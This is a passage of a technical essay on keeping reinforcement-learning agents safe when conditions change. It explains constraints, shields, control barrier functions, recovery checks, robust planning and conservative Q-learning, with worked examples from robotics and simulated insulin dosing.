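Suppose an agent must learn from 20 examples, and an error is as informative as a supervisor's answer. If each error carries a penalty of 1,000 and each question a penalty of 5, the total penalty is 20,000 for learning from errors and 100 for asking. If an error is only a stumble with a penalty of 2, the total for trial and error is 40, which is less than for asking. If the first error destroys the robot, it can't learn from any more examples. Li and colleagues' robot needs 0.4 seconds to estimate a change, and even that may be too long at the edge of a drop.

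*SLowRL* (2026) warns that simply continuing to train on the robot hardware risks mechanical failure. Its method restricts how much of the policy can change and uses a separate recovery policy to keep the robot safe. Safety violations fell almost to zero, and training took 46.5% less time than with standard PPO. The method again requires a policy that can already recover, which may not exist for a truly unfamiliar state.

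Further training can also make a good policy worse at first. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), which draws on more than 100 training runs on three kinds of robot, attributes this to a critic that has not yet adjusted to real conditions and so misguides the policy. Keeping earlier data and updating the policy more slowly than the critic made training reliable.

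Training in a learned model avoids most of the physical risk, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports real-world success rates up to 65% higher with this approach. But someone still has to collect data under the new conditions. Dai and colleagues chose policies they considered controllable, although the standard policy failed every trial in those conditions. They name safer data collection as their next task.

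### Paying before deployment or during it

Computation was a small part of the resources the maze experiments needed. In the two simpler mazes, a run on one high-end graphics processor took about 40 minutes with domain randomization and 80 with the regret-based methods, which need extra play to evaluate levels. The main experiments took about 1,200 processor hours, but the runs themselves needed no supervisor.

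Building the simulator and its levels is likely to take more work. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) describes creating and ordering suitable training environments as still largely manual work. If it takes an engineer 500 hours, a supervisor could answer 15,000 questions in the same time, at two minutes each. A fleet of 20 robots that each ask once an hour would ask that many questions in 750 hours, or about a month of continuous operation. A single robot would take about 20 months.

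Wider training is therefore a better choice for a large fleet that will meet the same foreseeable change many times. For a single robot, or a change that may never happen, asking can take less staff time because the supervisor helps only when the robot asks. The calculation also assumes that training makes all those questions unnecessary. If training prevents only half of them, the fleet would need two months to save as much time as the engineer spent, and someone would still have to be available to answer the rest.

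## Constraints, shields and pessimism

Restricting an agent requires different foresight from widening its training. The designer has to know which outcomes to prevent, or where the agent has little evidence, but doesn't have to list every state in which trouble could arise.

### A limit on average harm

A constrained Markov decision process gives each step a cost as well as a reward. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, write the agent's problem as

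maximize V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ

where V_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in one episode, V_c(π) is its expected total cost and τ is the limit. If each collision costs 1 and τ is 0.01, the policy may still cause about 10 collisions in 1,000 episodes.

Because the limit applies to an average, an agent can meet it and still fail every time in a particular situation. Suppose a ramp is icy in 1% of training episodes, and a robot always falls off it when it is icy but never has an accident otherwise. The robot's accident rate is 1%, which is exactly the limit. If the ramp is icy in 20% of episodes after deployment, the same policy causes about 200 accidents in 1,000 episodes.

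Many algorithms enforce the limit by training the policy to maximize V_r − λV_c, raising the weight λ while the cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. After training, the policy runs without any further check on its costs.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested whether policies trained under such limits remain safe for new patients. The agents recommended insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Each agent trained on one patient and then treated others. The main measure was the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

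With seven of the eight algorithms, the share of time that glucose stayed in range was 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points lower for the new patients. For PPO-Lag, which penalizes constraint violations, it fell from 85.3% to 75.2%, or about 2.4 more hours a day outside the range. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, did two percentage points better on the new patients, but it kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time for either group. Training on only one patient makes this a severe test, and training on many varied simulated patients (domain randomization) would probably narrow the gap.

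### Staying within the limit while learning

An agent that is still learning the costs of its actions can exceed the limit many times before it finds a good policy. Some earlier analyses allowed safe episodes to offset unsafe ones. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) object in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash. Like Liu and colleagues, they design an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode.

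Plaut and colleagues point out that both results rely on three strong assumptions: the agent knows a strictly safe policy from the start, the environment periodically resets the agent, and the agent observes the safety costs. The agent needs the safe policy because it has no data before the first episode, when any other policy might exceed the limit. Stradi and colleagues note that the guarantee is impossible without such knowledge, even if each episode is a single choice. They expect many applications to have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint, but stopping was not such a policy for the robotaxis in San Francisco.

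Liu and colleagues' algorithm estimates the cost of an action pessimistically, as

average observed cost + (1 + H|S|) · √(Z/N)

Here H is the number of steps per episode, |S| is the number of states, N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state at that step, and Z is a term that grows slowly with the size of the problem. The agent may use only policies whose total estimated cost is within the limit. Among those, it chooses the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward, so it still explores. Until its estimates are precise enough, it repeats the known safe policy.

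That can take a very long time. Suppose there are 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, a million episodes and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. At the end, the agent would still add about 0.53 to the estimated cost of even an action it had taken in every episode. If the limit for the whole episode is 0.01, the agent repeats the safe policy for all million episodes.

Stradi and colleagues' algorithm mixes the safe policy with a new one instead. As Zuo and Stradi (2026) explain in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, it runs the safe policy with a probability of

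(w − τ)/(w − β)

where w is a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost, β is the cost of the safe policy and w is above the limit τ. With τ = 0.01, β = 0.002 and w = 0.05, the agent runs the new policy in one episode out of six. If β is 0.009, it does so in only one out of 41. The average stays within the limit, although the new policy by itself might exceed it fivefold.

The agent therefore learns slowly if its safe policy only just meets the limit. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first searches for a policy with a larger safety margin, while staying within the limit. Let d be the margin of the known policy and ρ the largest margin any policy could have. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the search changes the bound on regret over T episodes from √T/d to √T/ρ + 1/(dρ). For d = 0.001, ρ = 0.008 and a million episodes, the bound falls from 1,000,000 to 250,000. They also prove that, apart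 from logarithms, no algorithm that always stays within the limit can have a better worst-case bound.

These guarantees also assume that the environment's transition probabilities never change. Liu and colleagues' algorithm is appropriately cautious about actions that the agent has rarely tried, giving them a high estimated cost. But if friction changes after a million visits to a state, the visit count N is still a million, so the safety term stays small even though most of the data were collected under the old friction.

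### Replacing unsafe actions

A designer can also use a shield, a filter that checks each action just before the agent takes it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe this method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The designer writes a safety rule and a simplified model of what the environment can do. An algorithm then builds the shield by treating the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. The shield permits an action only if the agent could still keep to the rule whatever the environment did next within the model. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or replace the agent's choice if it isn't permitted.

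For example, suppose the rule is that a water tank must never hold less than 1 liter. Once the agent opens the drain valve, it stays open for three seconds, and in the model at most 2 liters flow out per second. If the agent chooses "open" when the tank holds 6 liters, the tank could empty, so the shield replaces the action with "keep closed". The shield permits "open" only when the tank holds at least 7 liters.

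Suppose the valve has worn, and 3 liters flow out per second. The agent opens the valve at 7 liters, the shield permits it, and the tank runs dry before the valve can close. A model that allowed for 3 liters per second would have prevented this, but the agent could never open the valve below 10 liters, even if the valve were in good condition.

The shield doesn't need to know the agent's reward or how its policy works. Its model of the environment can be coarse, but it must include every relevant way the real environment can behave. This is the condition most likely to fail in a state that nobody anticipated.

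For continuous movements, engineers often use a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues explain in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). The designer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states x and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then finds the command u closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach.

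Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 meters from a wall, so h is its distance in meters minus 0.5. With α(h) = h, its speed toward the wall in meters per second can be at most h. Two meters from the wall, h is 1.5, and the filter reduces a proposed speed of 2 to 1.5. At 0.7 meters, the speed limit is 0.2.

To calculate ḣ, the filter needs a model of how the robot responds to commands. If the floor slopes and adds an unmodeled 0.4 meters per second toward the wall, the robot crosses the boundary even when the filter commands it to stop. The filter then commands it to reverse. If the policy keeps proposing to drive forward, the robot comes to rest 0.1 meters from the wall. If the slope added 0.6 meters per second instead, the robot would hit the wall. Ames and colleagues note that the condition drives a system back toward the safe set after noise or modeling errors, but the example shows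 that this works only when the error is small enough.

### Forecasting the effect of an action

Kwon and colleagues tried to make up for the loss of safety on new patients by using a shield that learns its model. The shield pairs each of the policy's most likely insulin doses with every possible meal size and forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair. A neural network makes the forecasts and adapts them to the patient's recent readings.

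The shield penalizes an action if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL, although the clinical limit is 70. If the probability that the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL is at most α, any action the shield permits keeps glucose at 70 or above with a probability of at least 1 − α. For example, suppose the shield permits a dose with a forecast low of 84. If the true low is 76, glucose stays above the clinical limit despite the error, but if the patient is unusually sensitive to insulin and the true low is 62, the shield has permitted a harmful dose.

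The table shows how many percentage points the shield added to the time in range for each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Type 1 diabetes | Type 2 with insulin pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | +8.05 | +14.15 | +4.46 |
| CPO | +4.70 | +13.54 | +5.17 |
| RCPO | +6.90 | +12.73 | +0.93 |
| CRPO | +7.83 | +7.96 | +11.80 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.79 | +4.13 | +0.67 |
| FOCOPS | +3.07 | +3.48 | +5.44 |
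| CUP | −0.22 | +4.22 | +3.66 |
| PCPO | −0.14 | +2.00 | +2.92 |

The gains in time in range are large enough to matter for most algorithms, but without a pump, the shield also made glucose more variable under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag.

The shield helped the worst policy, PCPO, very little because it lowers the probability of a dangerous action without ruling it out. If a policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 0.98 and a safe one 0.02, a penalty that divides the dangerous dose's weight by 20 still leaves it with about a 71% chance of being picked. The guarantee covers only permitted actions, so it doesn't apply here.

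A simpler shield with fixed glucose thresholds often did worse than no shield. It responded to high glucose with large insulin doses, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, which raised it again. A rule that is sensible for one decision can therefore be harmful when repeated. The forecasting shield had a related problem between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where small forecast errors triggered repeated corrections. Kwon and colleagues switched the forecasts off in that range and relied on the policy. They also warn that unreported meals or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts.

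### Keeping a way back

A filter that checks only the current state can allow an action that makes a later failure unavoidable. On a dry floor, a robot moving at 2 meters per second that can brake at 4 meters per second squared needs half a meter to stop. On a wet floor, where it can brake at only 1 meter per second squared, it needs two meters. If an obstacle is one meter away, the robot can stop in time on the dry floor but not on the wet one.

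A recovery policy is a separate controller that brings the agent back to safe or familiar states. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, give a precise test of whether such a maneuver is still available:

h(x_b(t)) > 0 for all t from 0 to T, and h_B(x_b(T)) > 0

Here x_b(t) is the state that the recovery maneuver would reach after time t. The first condition requires the whole maneuver to be safe. The second uses h_B, which is positive in a set of states where the same controller can keep the system safe from then on. The filter adjusts the agent's action so that both conditions continue to hold.

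In Cinun and Hu's tests with a four-legged robot, the maneuver is to slow down and stop. The filter uses 120 laser distance readings and checks the predicted path at 20 moments, which gives 2,400 future distances. It combines these with its other conditions into a single number, so it can calculate the correction with one formula.

Stopping makes the robot safe but leaves it in the unfamiliar place. To return to familiar states, it must undo what it has done, for example by backing out of a strange corridor. It has to start while the maneuver is still possible, and the recovery policy must work in the unfamiliar state. A learned recovery policy may fail there for the same reason as the main policy. Braking requires less knowledge, although it still needs enough friction.

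Cinun and Hu trained their policies on five obstacle courses and tested them on three new simulated ones. The low-shift course had more obstacles, the medium-shift course had narrower passages, and the high-shift course had obstacles of new sizes and shapes with even tighter gaps. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs in which the robot reached its goal.

| Method | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
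|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 |
| Filter on the current state, numerical solver | 58.8 | 43.2 | 18.0 |
| Filter on the current state, formula | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 |
| Filter with recovery check, numerical solver | 99.4 | 75.0 | 67.4 |
| SAFTER (recovery check, formula) | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 |

Checking for a way back helped in tests on a real robot. Over 30 runs in each of two layouts, SAFTER succeeded 22 times in the first and 23 in the second. The best competing method succeeded 19 and 5 times.

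SAFTER still failed in 38.6% of high-shift runs, through collisions, falls or contact with the boundary wall. Its mathematical guarantee covers a simplified model that moves smoothly across a flat floor, while the robot walks on legs and receives a new command from the policy ten times a second.

Another result shows that the filter is far from guaranteeing safety by itself. Cinun and Hu trained a second policy with the same filter but a cruder calculation of how the filter would alter its actions. This policy succeeded in only 6.2% of high-shift runs and failed in the other 93.8%, with no timeouts. If the filter could prevent every accident, a bad policy would have left the robot standing still or going in circles until time ran out. The robot's safety therefore depended heavily on a policy that had learned to work with the filter.

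In successful runs, SAFTER was also generally slower than the filters that checked only the current state, and it took wider detours around obstacles. Penalizing the policy during training for needing corrections had mixed effects. Without the penalty, success rose to 76.2% on the high-shift course but fell slightly to 95.6% on the low-shift course.

### Planning for the worst model

In a robust Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set 𝒫 of possible transition functions instead of one. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

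max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of V(π; P)

where V(π; P) is the expected return of policy π if P describes the environment.

Suppose a robot can take a short route with a reward of 10 or a long one with a reward of 5. On the short route it may slip, which carries a penalty of 100. If the designer believes the chance of slipping is between 1% and 10%, the short route's expected reward is between 9 and 0. The robust agent takes the long route because 5 is better than the worst case of 0. If the true chance is 1%, it gives up an average of 4 per trip.

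A narrower set reduces this loss but also the protection, because the agent has no defense against a change that the designer left out of the set. If the set covers only 1% to 3%, the short route is worth at least 7 and the agent takes it. If a spill then raises the true chance to 30%, the route is worth −20.

Protection against one kind of change may not carry over to another. For example, a robot that plans for slippery floors could still crash if its commands arrive late. *RobustRLlib*, a 2026 software library and benchmark, therefore tests 17 algorithms on different kinds of change, including altered dynamics, altered actions and delays.

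### Distrusting actions outside the data

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on recorded behavior, without letting it try actions itself. The agent learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the future reward of action a in state s. These estimates may be much too high for actions that aren't in the records, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to choose the overestimated ones.

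Conservative Q-learning counters this with an extra term in the training loss:

α · (average of [log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)] − average of Q(s, a_data))

Both averages are taken over states in the records, a_data is the recorded action, and α sets the strength of the term. The first part lowers the values of all actions, especially those with high estimates, and the second part raises the value of the recorded actions.

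Suppose a robot's records always show it braking in a certain state. The network estimates a value of 5 for braking and 7 for swerving, an action that never appears in the records for that state. The difference in brackets is then about 2.1. Training reduces it by lowering the estimate for swerving and raising the one for braking, while the ordinary training loss keeps the estimate for braking close to what the records support. Once the estimate for swerving falls below 5, the robot brakes. If swerving was really worth 7, the robot loses 2 by braking and will not discover the loss.

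The method doesn't need a model or a list of dangers, but it does need records that include good actions. It helps less in states that nobody anticipated, because the extra term applies only to states in the records. The term makes the agent cautious about unfamiliar actions in familiar states. In an unfamiliar state, the network extrapolates, and nothing ensures that its estimates are low. Even if the agent recognizes that every action is uncertain, pessimism may make all of them look bad without identifying the right one.

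Robust planning has a similar gap. It ranks actions by their worst outcome across the designer's set of models, but it doesn't identify the true model. The robot that always takes the long route never gathers evidence about the short one. To learn about the short route, it needs a safe experiment, new data or someone who knows.

### Asking when the filter intervenes

A filter can give a person time to tell the robot the right action, which the filter cannot supply itself. In the earlier example, a 3% chance of an accident while waiting raised the threshold for asking to 4.5%. If the filter holds the robot in a safe state and lowers that chance to 0.1%, the threshold drops to 1.6%, so asking becomes worthwhile in many more situations.

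The filter's corrections can also trigger requests for help, based on predicted harm instead of novelty. The agent could ask when the filter has changed several actions in a row or finds no safe action.

This trigger won't fire if the filter misjudges the state, so the designer should also check whether the state is familiar to the filter. *SEVI* (2026) describes a suitable measurement for a robot that inserts USB plugs. The robot has a safety critic, a network that predicts danger. In normal runs, the Mahalanobis distance between the critic's internal features and the training data averaged about 1.2. With new objects on the table and different cable arrangements, it rose above 8.5. A designer could let the critic decide alone when the distance is low and call a person when it is high.

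Some systems already combine restrictions with human help. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker learned its restrictions from a person's interventions, and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent defers to a mentor. Kwon and colleagues leave testing the diabetes shield with a clinician to future work. Such a test would need to measure how often the shield interrupts the clinician as well as the patients' time in range, because a cautious shield could question the clinician at almost every meal.
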